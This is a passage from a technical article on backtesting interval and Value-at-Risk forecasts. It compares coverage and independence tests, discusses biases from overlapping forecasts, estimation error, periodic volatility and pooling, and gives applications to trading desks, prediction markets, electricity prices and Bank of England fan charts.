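The Ljung–Box test uses correlations between exceedance indicators, the geometric test uses durations, and the CAViaR test uses a regression that includes the VaR forecast. As the record grows from 250 to 1,500 forecasts, the CAViaR test's power rises from 42% to 74%, while the power of LR_cc stays near 20%.

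The first-order alternative only partly explains this. The Ljung–Box test with one lag also compares only adjacent days, yet its power more than doubles. Unlike that test, LR_cc includes the coverage statistic, LR_uc, which is unusually small here. After a run of large losses, the losses enter the historical window and raise the VaR, which keeps the total number of exceedances closer to its target than it would be by chance. With 1,500 forecasts, LR_uc rejects only 2.3% of records, compared with 10% if the forecasts were correct. LR_cc therefore reaches its critical value only when the evidence of clustering is stronger.

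For desk 3, with 1,500 forecasts at 1%, LR_cc rejects 3.1% of the faulty records, so it passes them more often than it would pass correct forecasts. The CAViaR test rejects 68.6%, and no other test in the comparison rejects more than 15%.

LR_cc detects clustering more often when there are more exceedances, but still less often than the other tests. With 1,500 forecasts at 5% for desk 1, LR_cc rejects 32.8% of records, compared with 81.5% for Ljung–Box with five lags, 81.9% for the geometric test and 85.1% for CAViaR. In the longer records of 5% forecasts for desks 2 and 4, the geometric test rejects most often, at 90.0% and 93.6%.

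These rates also leave out records for which a test could not be computed. For desk 4 and a year of 1% forecasts, the geometric test rejects 40.6% of the usable records, which are 81.7% of the total, so it detects the fault in about 33% of all records. The share left out can be larger. Argyropoulos and Panopoulou (2019), in *Backtesting VaR and ES Under the Magnifying Glass*, simulated a different GARCH model and found zero or one exceedance in more than 40% of one-year records for a 1% VaR from historical simulation.

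### The bank's actual forecasts

Berkowitz and colleagues also tested the VaR forecasts that the bank had issued for the four desks. The bank used historical simulation for all of them, at the 1% level:

| Desk | Days | Exceedances (expected) | LR_cc p-value | Ljung–Box (5 lags) p-value | CAViaR p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 873 | 9 (9) | 0.963 | 0.551 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 811 | 5 (8) | 0.320 | 0.838 | 0.131 |
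| 3 | 623 | 1 (6) | 0.018 | 0.992 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 623 | 4 (6) | 0.369 | 0.009 | 0.177 |

LR_cc rejects only for desk 3, because of its low exceedance count rather than clustering. The Ljung–Box test measures correlations around the observed exceedance rate and does not use the nominal rate, so it does not detect the low count.

For desk 4, the Ljung–Box test with five lags rejects, but LR_cc does not. The five-lag statistic is 38.6, about what four exceedances in 623 days would produce if a single pair fell two to five days apart. The one-lag statistic is only 0.03, which implies that no two exceedances fell on consecutive days. A first-order test can therefore miss a nearby pair, but one pair is weak evidence that the VaR is faulty.

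Berkowitz and colleagues conclude that clustering is severe enough to reject the VaR models of two desks. Their only rejection for desk 2 came from a version of the CAViaR test that used all four desks' VaR forecasts and had a p-value of 0.040. They report 33 p-values for the desks other than desk 3, and three of these are below 0.10. We would expect about three that low by chance if all three desks' forecasts were correct. The data are therefore consistent with clustering but are weak evidence for it.

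### How the rival tests gain power

The simplest extension is to use correlations over several days. If r_j is the correlation between exceedance indicators j dates apart, the Ljung–Box statistic with m lags is

LB(m) = T(T + 2) Σ r_j² / (T − j), summed over j = 1, …, m.

In the example with calm and turbulent periods, each of the first five correlations would be about 0.09, and the statistic would combine all five. The examiner has to choose the number of lags, m, in advance. With too few lags, the test misses slow clustering, while unnecessary lags add noise and raise the critical value. The examiner also needs a separate test for the exceedance rate, as desk 3 shows.

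Duration tests avoid choosing a number of lags. If D is the number of days from one exceedance to the next, correct forecasts imply

P(D = d) = (1 − p)^(d−1) p.

The chance of an exceedance is then p on every day, however long it has been since the last one. Clustering produces too many short durations and too many long ones. The Weibull test replaces the constant chance with the hazard function a^b · b · D^(b−1). This function is constant when b = 1, which corresponds to independence, and falls as the duration D grows when b is below 1. A single parameter can therefore describe clustering over many days.

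The Weibull distribution is continuous, although durations are whole days. Monte Carlo p-values correct the resulting error in size, but they don't restore lost power. The geometric test in Berkowitz and colleagues' comparison uses a discrete distribution. With 1,500 forecasts at 5% for desk 4, it rejects 93.6% of records, while the Weibull test rejects 67.7%. Both tests require at least two exceedances, numerical optimization, and an allowance for the incomplete durations at the start and end of the record. Neither uses the order of the durations. Christoffersen and Pelletier tried a third test in which each expected duration depends on the previous one, but its performance was erratic.

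Regression tests gain power by using more than the exceedance record. Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test regresses I_t − p on its own past values and on other information available when the forecast was made, usually including the VaR. Under the null hypothesis, all the coefficients are zero. Linear regression is poorly suited to an outcome that is either 0 or 1, so Berkowitz and colleagues' CAViaR test uses a logistic regression, with the previous indicator and the VaR as explanatory variables.

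Historical simulation lags behind changes in volatility, so the level of the VaR can help predict exceedances even when they show little clustering. This may explain why only the CAViaR test had much power for desk 3.

The choice of variables matters, though. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* tests the calibration of 1% VaR forecasts for S&P 500 futures from 2008 to the start of 2022, using the VaR forecast as the only explanatory variable. The test did not reject historical simulation (p-value 0.321), although that method had the worst average forecast score of the three compared. The paper classifies the competing tests by the information each one conditions on, which helps show what passing a test covers.

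A regression test requires extra data that an outside examiner may not have. It also makes Monte Carlo p-values harder to compute, because the null hypothesis specifies how exceedances occur but not how the VaR moves. Berkowitz and colleagues simulated the VaR series from a GARCH model, independently of the simulated exceedances. This is reasonable, but the p-values are no longer guaranteed to be exact, because in practice the losses that cause exceedances also affect later VaR forecasts.

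In *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns*, a dynamic quantile test with four lags rejected one set of 1% VaR forecasts with a p-value of 0.017, while LR_cc gave 0.137. The paper attributes the difference to the dynamic quantile test's greater power, but part of it may come from an inaccurate p-value. The 0.017 was calculated from a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom, although the record had only nine exceedances, and Argyropoulos and Panopoulou found clear errors in the size of dynamic quantile tests of conditional coverage for 1% VaR.

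Nielsen (2017), in *Tales From the Unit Interval*, proposes a test closer to Christoffersen's. A full Markov chain with a memory of k dates needs 2^k probabilities, or 32 for a five-day memory. Nielsen reduces these to two, one for dates with at least one exceedance in the previous k dates and one for all other dates. The likelihood ratios have the same form as in Christoffersen's test, the joint statistic still splits into coverage and independence parts, and k = 1 gives the original test.

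In the earlier example of 250 forecasts with exceedances on days 100, 102 and 104, LR_ind was 0.07. With k = 5, nine dates have an exceedance in the previous five days, and two of them are exceedances themselves. The other 236 dates include only one exceedance, and the independence statistic rises to 9.9. With k = 20 it falls to 5.6, because the same two exceedances are now spread over 24 dates. A larger k also uses up more observations at the start of the record. Nielsen suggests 5, 10 or 20 for daily data, but finds no clear best choice. Trying several values of k and reporting the most significant result would produce too many false rejections unless the same search were run on each simulated record.

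Another duration test, which Candelon and colleagues proposed in 2011, requires no specific alternative to the geometric distribution. It uses the generalized method of moments (GMM), which checks whether certain averages equal the values implied by the null hypothesis. The first is the average of

M_1(D) = (1 − pD) / √(1 − p),

which has mean zero if the average duration is 1/p. Further polynomials check the spread and shape of the distribution. The examiner can test coverage with the promised p, or test independence with an estimated rate. The choice of how many polynomials to use resembles the choice of lags in a Ljung–Box test.

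Ziggel and colleagues instead add up the squares of the gaps between exceedances, including the gaps before the first and after the last, and simulate the critical values. The sum is smallest when exceedances are evenly spaced. It is 31,324 for exceedances on days 100, 102 and 104, while three exceedances at random dates average about 25,000. The difference is only about one standard deviation, because a tight cluster in the middle of the record still splits the remaining days fairly evenly. Nielsen's statistic with k = 5 gives much stronger evidence of clustering in the same record, so no single test is best for every pattern.

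In Argyropoulos and Panopoulou's simulations, only the GMM test and Ziggel and colleagues' test had the correct size for every exceedance rate and record length. Both were among the most powerful independence tests for 5% VaR, with rejection rates of up to 67%. But for one year of 1% VaR, nearly every test rejected only 5% to 20% of the historical-simulation forecasts. Argyropoulos and Panopoulou recommend using two years of data and a higher exceedance rate, such as 2.5% or 5%. The longer record is sensible if the bank's methods haven't changed. But testing a 5% VaR doesn't replace testing a 1% VaR, because a model can predict moderate losses well and still be wrong about extreme ones.

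An examiner could also get more exceedances by pooling several series. Berkowitz and colleagues mention this for the four desks, but it requires the desks to be independent, which they consider unlikely. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* identifies another problem. If exceedance rates differ between series, an exceedance in the pooled data is more likely to come from a high-rate series, and so is the date after it. The pooled data then appear clustered even if exceedances are independent within each series.

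In that paper, the pooled differences between π̂_11 and π̂_01 for two forecasting methods were 0.07 and 0.11, and came entirely from differences between contracts. For another method, pooling hid that adjacent exceedances were unusually rare. The paper's alternative is to count adjacent pairs within each contract, given that contract's number of exceedances. The p-values can be computed by shuffling exceedances only within contracts.

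### Joint or separate tests

Argyropoulos and Panopoulou recommend testing coverage and independence separately. In their simulations, joint tests had larger errors in size than separate ones and only slightly more power. They then tested VaR forecasts for the S&P 500 from 2011 to 2014, and in some cases a separate test rejected a faulty method that the joint test did not reject.

The argument from size is much weaker with Monte Carlo p-values, because they correct the size of either kind of test. The reported power figures are also hard to compare because they are raw rejection rates, and a test that rejects too many correct forecasts will usually reject more faulty ones as well. For example, one test that combines several VaR levels rejected up to 99% of the historical-simulation forecasts at 5%, but it also rejected far too many correct forecasts.

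There is still a good case for separate tests when the exceedance rate is about right but the exceedances cluster. In *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns*, a 1% VaR model, refitted every quarter, had six exceedances in 572 days, with an LR_uc of 0.014 and an LR_ind of 3.97. The paper counts the model as passing because LR_cc is 3.98, with a p-value of 0.137. LR_ind alone has a chi-squared p-value of 0.046. Shuffling the six exceedances gives a p-value of about 0.052, the probability that at least two would be adjacent by chance. This is borderline evidence of clustering, which the joint test misses.

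The simulations at the start of this section don't account for the extra false rejections that come from running two separate tests. An examiner who runs both at the 5% level and rejects if either one does will reject nearly 10% of correct forecasts. To keep the total near 5%, each test needs a level of about 2.5%, which raises the chi-squared critical value from 3.84 to 5.02. The joint test's critical value is 5.99, but LR_uc contributes about 1 to the joint statistic on average when exceedances are independent and occur at the promised rate. With these critical values, the two approaches have similar power against pure clustering. Separate tests do better when LR_uc is unusually small, as with historical simulation, and the joint test does better when the forecasts have moderate faults in both coverage and independence.

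The examiner can also increase the test's power by deciding in advance which direction matters. A supervisor worried about excessive risk may care only about too many exceedances, and Ziggel and colleagues found that one-sided coverage tests have significantly more power. Kupiec's test can also be made one-sided by using the signed square root of LR_uc, although they present one-sided testing as an advantage of their own test over existing ones. Similarly, the signed square root of LR_ind gives a test for clustering alone.

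## Forecasts for which independent exceedances are the wrong benchmark

A Monte Carlo p-value is exact only for the simulated null hypothesis. So far, the simulated exceedances have been independent, with the same probability p at every date. Good forecasts can produce dependent exceedances when they are made several dates ahead, because they share shocks, or when their intervals are built from estimated parameters, because they share estimation errors. In other records, the exceedance rate varies by time of day or from one series to another, and this variation can raise LR_ind even when exceedances on successive dates are independent. Running more simulations doesn't help, because every simulated record comes from the wrong distribution.

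### Forecasts that overlap

Suppose the temperature forecaster looks two days ahead, forecasting Wednesday on Monday evening and Thursday on Tuesday evening. Each day's temperature equals the previous day's plus a shock, and the shocks are independent and normal with the same known variance. The forecaster issues ideal 95% intervals. Wednesday's forecast error is the sum of Tuesday's and Wednesday's shocks, and Thursday's is the sum of Wednesday's and Thursday's shocks. Both errors include Wednesday's shock, so their correlation is 0.5. The errors for Wednesday and Friday have no shock in common.

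A large shock on Wednesday can push both Wednesday's and Thursday's temperatures outside their intervals. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both are exceedances is 0.93%, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. This gives

π_11 = 0.0093 / 0.05 ≈ 18.5% and π_01 = (0.05 − 0.0093) / 0.95 ≈ 4.3%.

The forecaster made no error, because the forecast for Thursday went out on Tuesday evening, before anyone knew whether Wednesday would bring an exceedance. For a forecast made h dates ahead, H_t includes the indicators only up to I_(t−h). The earlier proof then shows that I_t is independent of indicators h or more dates before it, but does not rule out dependence on those from the h − 1 dates in between.

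The tests reject too often. In this example the correlation between successive indicators is about 0.14. Judging by the Markov chain simulations described earlier, LR_ind would probably reject this faultless forecaster more than half the time in a record of 572 forecasts. The dependence also raises the variance of the exceedance count by about 28%, so in long records LR_uc would reject about 8.4% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

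The same problem would arise if the bank with three exceedances, two of them adjacent, had made its 250 daily forecasts for losses over the next two days. A correct 1% VaR would then produce adjacent exceedances in roughly a quarter of years, instead of 2.4%, so the bank's pair would be weak evidence of a fault.

Diebold and colleagues suggest a remedy for density forecasts, which give a full probability distribution, that works equally well for exceedance indicators. For h-step forecasts, the examiner splits the record into h interleaved subsequences. When h = 2, one contains dates 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the other dates 2, 4, 6 and so on. If the forecasts are correct, the indicators within each subsequence are independent, so an ordinary Monte Carlo p-value is valid for each one. The examiner tests each subsequence at level α/h and rejects the forecasts if any of the h tests rejects. This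 Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of at least one false rejection at or below α, however strongly the subsequences depend on one another, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, h × α/h.

Diebold and colleagues call this splitting inefficient but expect it to reduce power only slightly in very large high-frequency datasets. It reduces power much more in a year of daily data. With 250 two-step forecasts and a 5% exceedance probability, each subsequence has 125 forecasts and about six expected exceedances, and each test must use a 2.5% level. With ten-step forecasts, each subsequence has only 25 forecasts and 1.25 expected exceedances, and the level falls to 0.5%. The probability that a subsequence has exactly two exceedances and that they are adjacent is 1.8% under the null hypothesis, so even that pattern can't lead to rejection at the 0.5% level.

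Simulating overlapping h-step forecasts directly would use the whole record, but the examiner would need to know how strongly the errors depend on one another. Conditional coverage rules out dependence at lag h and beyond but allows any amount at shorter lags, so it doesn't determine how much dependence to simulate.

### Intervals built from estimated parameters

Most interval forecasts come from models with estimated parameters. Suppose daily returns are normal with mean zero and constant volatility, and a bank estimates the volatility from 250 days. The estimate will typically be wrong by about 4.5%, so the true exceedance rate of the bank's 5% VaR will typically be between 4.3% and 5.8%. If the bank keeps this estimate for the next 500 days, the same error affects every forecast. The number of exceedances then varies more than it would under the null hypothesis, because it reflects both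 chance in the 500 days and the estimation error from the first 250.

Escanciano and Olmo (2007), in *Backtesting Parametric Value-at-Risk with Estimation Risk*, work out the effect on the coverage test for large samples. Let R be the number of observations the forecaster uses for the first estimate, T the number of forecasts the examiner evaluates, and κ the limit of T/R as both grow. They study the scaled sum

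S = (1/√T) Σ (I_t − p).

If the parameters are known and the forecasts are correct, S is approximately normal with variance p(1 − p). With one estimated parameter, the variance becomes

σ² = p(1 − p) + 2λ₁Ac + λ₂A²V.

Here A is the average change in the exceedance probability per unit change in the parameter, V is the variance of the estimate multiplied by R, and c is the covariance between an exceedance and the same observation's contribution to the estimation error. With several parameters, A, c and V become vectors and a matrix. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ depend on how the forecaster updates the estimate. The last column applies the formula to the example above, with R = 250 and T = 500, for a nominal 5% test:

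| Estimation scheme | λ₁ | λ₂ | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: estimate once | 0 | κ | 12.2% |
| Recursive: use all data so far | 1 − ln(1 + κ)/κ | 2[1 − ln(1 + κ)/κ] | 5.0% |
| Rolling: use the last R observations, κ ≤ 1 | κ/2 | κ − κ²/3 | – |
| Rolling: use the last R observations, κ > 1 | 1 − 1/(2κ) | 1 − 1/(3κ) | 2.8% |

With a fixed estimate, the test rejects too often unless A or κ is zero. Under the other schemes, the covariance term can offset the extra variance. In the example, large losses raise both the number of exceedances and the estimated volatility, which makes later exceedances less likely. With recursive estimation, the covariance term exactly cancels the extra variance in the formula. With rolling estimation, it more than offsets the extra variance, so the test rejects too rarely. Historical simulation tends to correct itself in the same way, which is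 why LR_uc rejected so few of the simulated trading-desk records.

Estimation error is negligible when the estimation sample is much longer than the evaluation period. If the bank in the example estimated its volatility from 1,000 days of data and the examiner tested 250 forecasts, the size with a fixed estimate would be only 5.9%. But Escanciano and Olmo note that in practice the two periods are often similar in length. In their simulations of a GARCH model with a fixed estimate, the calculated size exceeded the nominal 5% by as much as 9 percentage points, with R = 250 and T = 500.

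Estimation error affects tests of dependence less. An error that changes the exceedance probability equally at every date leaves successive exceedances independent, given that error. Escanciano and Olmo's second theorem implies that estimation error affects the covariance between exceedances only if the VaR's sensitivity to the parameters is related to past exceedances, as it can be in a GARCH model. They also simulated a joint test, different from LR_cc, based on adjacent exceedances. Estimation error had almost no effect on this test at 1% but a clear effect at 10%.

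They correct for this by estimating σ² and dividing S by σ̂ instead of √(p(1 − p)). They applied the correction to the S&P 500, fitting a GARCH model to 250 days and testing it on the next 250, for five successive periods starting in February 2000. In the third period, the 5% VaR had four exceedances against an expected 12.5. The test rejects at the 5% level with the uncorrected statistic of −2.47, but not with the corrected one of −1.73.

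This correction does not address the shortage of exceedances. In the first period, the 1% VaR had four exceedances, and the joint statistic was 39.1 before correction and 37.4 after it. Both values appear overwhelmingly significant against a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, but a single pair of exceedances on adjacent days is enough to give a statistic of 39, and 2.4% of one-year records from a correct model contain at least one such pair. Escanciano and Olmo attribute the rejection to a lack of data rather than a real failure of the model.

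The direction of the error also changes if the examiner tests the model on the data used to fit it. Escanciano and Olmo, in *Specification Tests in Parametric Value-at-Risk Models*, simulated this for a 1% VaR with 500 to 2,000 observations. At a nominal 5% level, the uncorrected coverage test rejected only 1.2% to 1.8% of correct models, while the corrected test rejected 3.8% to 7.5%. Fitting the model pulls the observed exceedance rate toward p. In the extreme case where the VaR is the sample's 5% quantile, the observed rate is 5% by construction, so the test never rejects.

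Whether to correct the test depends on what the examiner wants to know. Tsyplakov argues that an examiner should take forecasts at face value, and that any allowance for parameter uncertainty belongs in the forecasts. Diebold and colleagues also deliberately ignored estimation error, partly because many forecasts, such as survey forecasts, don't come from a model. They accepted that a correction could be useful in small samples.

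If the examiner wants to know whether users got the promised coverage, a rate of 5.8% is a fault, whatever caused it. The correction is for testing whether the forecaster's model would be right with the true parameters. It also requires the model and its estimation method, so an outside examiner who has only the exceedance record can't apply it.

A forecaster can avoid the problem in the normal example by re-estimating volatility each day from all past returns and taking the VaR from a Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the estimate. The exceedances are then independent and occur at exactly the nominal rate. Widening the intervals without updating the estimate corrects the average rate, but the exceedances remain dependent because the forecasts all share the same estimation error.

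### Volatility that follows the clock or the calendar

Volatility often rises at predictable times, such as the opening of a market. If the intervals don't widen to match, exceedances are concentrated at those times. Suppose a forecaster issues eight hourly intervals a day, and the chance of an exceedance is 26% in the first hour and 2% in each of the other seven. The average is 5%, which equals the nominal rate. Given the hour, the exceedances are independent.

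An exceedance is most likely in the first hour, which is always followed by a low-risk hour. The chance of an exceedance is therefore only 3.2% in the hour after another exceedance, compared with 5.1% otherwise. Eight hours after an exceedance, the chance is 17.6%. LR_ind compares only successive hours, so it does not detect this strong daily pattern, only slightly fewer adjacent pairs of exceedances than independence would imply.

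The direction reverses if the volatile periods last longer. Suppose the chance of an exceedance in a daily forecast is 8% in winter and 2% in summer, with each season lasting half the year. Successive days nearly always fall in the same season, so the chance is 6.8% the day after an exceedance and 4.9% otherwise. Exceedances therefore appear to cluster from one day to the next, although yesterday's exceedance adds no information once the examiner knows the season.

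In both examples the forecasts are faulty, because the forecaster knew the hour or season in advance and could have used it. An examiner can therefore correctly reject conditional coverage but misidentify the cause. Both forecasters need intervals that vary with the hour or season rather than a model that reacts to recent exceedances.

Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found Christoffersen's Markov test inappropriate when volatility is periodic. They considered two alternatives, a regression-based test and a modified Markov test for independence. Using intraday returns on FTSE 100 index futures, they then evaluated intervals from several GARCH models and from periodic GARCH models, which allow for regular changes in volatility. Their conclusions about these intervals depended on which test they used.

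One test regresses I_t − p on a separate indicator for each hour and on the previous exceedance. The hourly coefficients show which hours have the wrong coverage, and the coefficient on the previous exceedance shows whether any dependence remains. To test independence alone, the examiner can shuffle exceedances only among the same hour on different days, which keeps each hour's exceedance count fixed.

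In the example with a volatile first hour, 250 days give 2,000 forecasts. If the exceedances are independent given the hour, we would expect about 3.2 adjacent pairs, compared with 5.0 under a constant 5% rate. A record with five pairs would therefore look normal under LR_ind, even though it has over 50% more pairs than we would expect from the hourly rates. But using hourly rates means the examiner must estimate or condition on eight rates instead of one, with few exceedances in each of the quiet hours.

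### Pooling series with different exceedance rates

As noted earlier, pooling series with different exceedance rates can make independent exceedances look clustered. To see how large the effect can be, take two equally long series whose exceedances are independent, with a rate of 2% in one and 10% in the other. In the pooled data, the chance of an exceedance after an exceedance is

(0.02² + 0.10²) / (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.7%.

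After a date without one, it is

(0.98 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.98 + 0.90) = 5.8%.

More data makes this false evidence of clustering stronger. In this example, the difference between the series adds about 0.7 to LR_ind for every 1,000 pooled steps. That difference alone contributes about 7 with 10,000 steps, well above the 5% critical value of 3.84, and about 720 with a million.

The remedy is to compare each series with its own exceedance rate. Suppose a series has K exceedances over N dates, and L of its steps connect consecutive observed dates. If the K exceedances fall at random, the expected number of adjacent pairs is

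μ = L · K(K − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

If one series of 1,000 dates has 20 exceedances and another has 100, and they fall at random within each series, the expected numbers of pairs on consecutive dates are 0.4 and 9.9, or 10.3 in total. Pooling the two series into a single population with 120 exceedances gives 7.1. The extra three or so pairs come entirely from the difference in exceedance rates.

### Hourly intervals for prediction-market prices

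A July 2026 paper, *Volatility in Prediction Markets*, shows how much this matters using hourly prices from August 2021 to April 2026 on Kalshi, an exchange for yes/no contracts on future events. It includes only contracts that had at least 48 hours with valid quotes. Each month, the researchers fitted their models to all earlier data and issued 95% intervals for the next hour's price. The test data contain about 6.75 million contract-hours from 41,348 contracts.

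To measure clustering, they add up the difference between observed and expected adjacent pairs over all contracts, and divide by the total number of steps:

C_rate = Σ (T_11,i − μ_i) / Σ L_i,

where i denotes the contract. C_rate is positive if exceedances cluster and negative if adjacent exceedances are unusually rare. A contract's overall exceedance rate can't create a difference, because μ_i already depends on its number of exceedances. For a permutation benchmark, they shuffle each contract's exceedances over its own observed hours and recalculate the statistic.

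The paper's structural model sets the interval width from the contract's price, the time until its outcome is known, the gap between buying and selling prices, and trading volume. Two extended versions also adjust the width for recent forecast errors. The ARCH version uses only the last hour's error, while the GARCH version has a longer memory. These are some of the results, alongside Christoffersen's test on the pooled data:

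| Method | Hours covered | C_rate × 1,000 | Pooled π̂_01 | Pooled π̂_11 | Pooled LR_ind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 91.9% | +4.24 | 5.0% | 22.1% | 66,653 |
| Structural with ARCH | 91.7% | −3.99 | 6.4% | 6.5% | 3.5 |
| Structural with GARCH | 95.5% | −0.76 | 3.5% | 4.2% | 127 |
| Plain ARCH | 98.6% | −0.11 | 1.1% | 12.2% | 14,556 |
| Plain GARCH | 99.1% | +0.19 | 0.7% | 7.4% | 5,270 |

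The pooled test can both signal clustering that is nearly absent within contracts and miss dependence that is present. For plain GARCH, an exceedance appears to make another ten times as likely, but C_rate is close to zero. The structural model with ARCH is the only method in the paper that passes the pooled test at the 5% level, yet its C_rate is strongly negative. The model seems to widen its intervals too much after a large error, which makes adjacent exceedances rare within contracts. In the pooled data, differences between contracts almost exactly cancel this effect.

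Poor intervals can also have a C_rate near zero. Plain GARCH covers 99.1% of hours instead of the nominal 95%, so its exceedances are too rare to produce many pairs. The structural model with GARCH is more convincing, because its coverage is 95.5% and its C_rate is less than a fifth of that of the structural model without GARCH in absolute value.

The permutation benchmark also assumes that contracts are independent, because it shuffles each one separately. Several contracts on the same event can react to the same news, so the paper bases its confidence intervals on a bootstrap that resamples whole events with all their contracts. For plain ARCH, the permutation z-statistic is far from zero at −6.0, but the bootstrap interval for C_rate × 1,000 runs from −0.19 to −0.02 and only just excludes zero.

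Shuffling within a contract also assumes that the exceedance rate is constant over the contract's life. Price movements become much larger in the final hours, and if the intervals don't widen enough, exceedances will cluster there. C_rate will then be positive even if one exceedance has no effect on the next, as in the seasonal example.

Gaps in the data can cause the opposite error. For the structural model with ARCH, 8.3% of all hours are exceedances, but the pooled probabilities imply a rate of only about 6.4% in hours that directly follow another observed hour. This suggests that exceedances are more common in other hours, such as those after a gap. Shuffling over all observed hours would then produce too many adjacent pairs and make C_rate too low. The paper may therefore overstate how rare adjacent exceedances are for this model.

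## Checking interval forecasts outside finance

A VaR forecast has one bound and an exceedance rate of a few percent at most, and banks check it on hundreds of daily outcomes. Forecasters of inflation, electricity prices or the weather usually give two bounds and promise less, often 50%, 80% or 90%. Their records can also be much shorter. The higher exceedance rate partly makes up for this, because the expected number of adjacent pairs grows with the square of p:

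| Record | Interval | Expected exceedances | Expected on each side | Expected adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 days | 99%, one bound | 2.5 | – | 0.025 |
| 778 days | 98% | 15.6 | 7.8 | 0.31 |
| 778 days | 80% | 156 | 78 | 31 |
| 40 quarters | 90% | 4 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 40 quarters | 50% | 20 | 10 | 9.8 |

Forty quarterly forecasts with 50% intervals contain more information about adjacent exceedances than 1,000 daily forecasts with 95% intervals, which we would expect to produce only 2.5 adjacent pairs.

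### Exceedances above and below

A central 90% interval should have 5% of outcomes below it and 5% above. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* that the usual check on total coverage does not test this split.

Suppose a temperature forecaster's 90% intervals have the right width but are centered half a standard deviation too cold. If temperatures are normally distributed, 12.6% of them will fall above the interval and 1.6% below, for a total of 14.2% instead of the expected 10%. If the intervals are also 12% too wide, about 9% will fall above and 1% below. The total is then about 10%, so checking it alone would miss both errors.

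A record of 250 such forecasts might have 23 exceedances above and two below. LR_uc is zero for the total of 25, but testing each side against its own 5% rate gives 7.5 for the exceedances above and 14.1 for those below, both greater than the critical value of 3.84.

The total and the split can also be tested separately. If a exceedances are above and b below, with k = a + b, the likelihood ratio statistic for the three categories (below, inside, above) is LR_uc plus

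LR_split = 2 [a ln(2a/k) + b ln(2b/k)].

The p-value for LR_split can be calculated without simulation. If the forecasts are correct, each exceedance is equally likely to be on either side, so a has the same distribution as the number of heads in k fair coin tosses. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 23 to 2 is about 0.00002.

The order of the exceedances on each side matters too. According to *Evaluating Quantile-Bounded and Expectile-Bounded Interval Forecasts* (Taylor, 2021), Christoffersen's 1998 paper includes a two-sided test, which requires exceedances below and above to occur at their own promised rates and neither kind to help predict the next exceedance on either side. The examiner counts steps between three states (below, inside and above), which gives nine cells instead of four. Repeated exceedances on the same side suggest that the interval's center adjusts slowly,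 and clusters that mix both sides suggest the same of its width. But some cells will have very few counts. With 250 forecasts at 90%, we would expect only 0.6 steps from one exceedance above to another. The Monte Carlo method still works if the examiner draws each simulated date as below, inside or above with probabilities 5%, 90% and 5%.

Testing how often outcomes fall outside an interval on each side makes sense only if the forecaster has specified the probability for each side. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, the shortest 90% interval runs from zero to 2.3 hours, so every outcome outside it is above it. A test that expects 5% of outcomes on each side would reject this forecast even though it is accurate. Askanazi and colleagues show how hard it is to compare intervals when the examiner knows only their nominal coverage, not which quantiles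 they represent. The forecaster should therefore state in advance whether the intervals are central.

### Electricity prices, hour by hour

In Europe's day-ahead electricity markets, traders submit bids for all 24 hours of the next day at once. In *From electricity prices to profits*, Weron and Maciejowska (2026) argue that the 24 prices are better seen as separate products than as successive observations. A forecaster who issues all 24 intervals together can't use an exceedance at 8 a.m. to adjust the interval for 9 a.m. Researchers therefore usually test each hour separately, comparing 8 a.m. today with 8 a.m. yesterday.

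Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski (2023), in *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach*, did this with Christoffersen's conditional coverage test for eight forecasting methods. They used 2,377 days of German day-ahead prices and 778 days each of German intraday and Polish day-ahead prices. The table gives the number of hours, out of 24, in which the test did not reject at the 5% level. Historical simulation and the conformal method both set the interval from past forecast errors, while the hybrid method (sFQRA in the paper) combines 673 point forecasts:

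| Market | Interval | Historical simulation | Conformal | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German day-ahead | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| German day-ahead | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| German day-ahead | 98% | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| German intraday | 50% | 9 | 19 | 20 |
| German intraday | 80% | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| German intraday | 98% | 7 | 20 | 23 |
| Polish day-ahead | 50% | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Polish day-ahead | 80% | 0 | 1 | 4 |
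| Polish day-ahead | 98% | 0 | 4 | 19 |

A correct method would pass in about 23 of the 24 hours on average, so the hybrid method does as well as one could hope for 98% intervals on the German intraday market. Comparing methods within a row is fair because they are tested on the same prices, but comparing rows is less fair. Maciejowska and colleagues attribute the failures on the German day-ahead market to the jump in volatility from 2021 to 2023, but that record is also three times as long, so an 80% interval passes a coverage test there only if its observed coverage is within about 1.6 percentage points of 80%, compared with 2.8 points for 778 days.

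The p-values appear to come from the chi-squared distribution, because the paper mentions no simulation. Using this approximation should matter little for the 50% and 80% intervals. For 98% intervals over 778 days, a correct forecaster would have only 0.31 pairs of consecutive misses on average, so simulated p-values would be safer.

Timing also affects the intraday results. The forecasts are issued at 10 a.m. the day before, when intraday prices for that day's later hours are not yet final. For those hours, the forecaster must issue the next day's interval before knowing whether the current day's failed. Correct forecasts can then have dependent exceedances on successive days, as overlapping forecasts can.

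Taylor applied a stricter two-sided test to 95% and 80% intervals from four methods for the Nord Pool market in northern Europe, with 1,255 daily forecasts for each hour. The test also checks whether the interval's own bounds help predict exceedances. Its p-values, from an asymptotic chi-squared distribution, were mostly small, so the test rejected conditional coverage for many hours. Even so, the two methods that let volatility change over time had clearly better interval scores (explained below) than the other two.

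### The Bank of England's fan charts

A fan chart surrounds a central forecast with nested bands, each with a stated probability. The Bank of England has published them for inflation since February 1996. Wallis (2004), in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*, lists the probability that each forecast gave to inflation being no higher than it turned out to be. An outcome was inside the central 50% band if this number, z, lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The published values are therefore enough to run the tests:

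| | Year-ahead | Current quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 22 | 26 |
| Outside the 50% band (expected) | 7 (11) | 10 (13) |
| Below / above | 4 / 3 | 5 / 5 |
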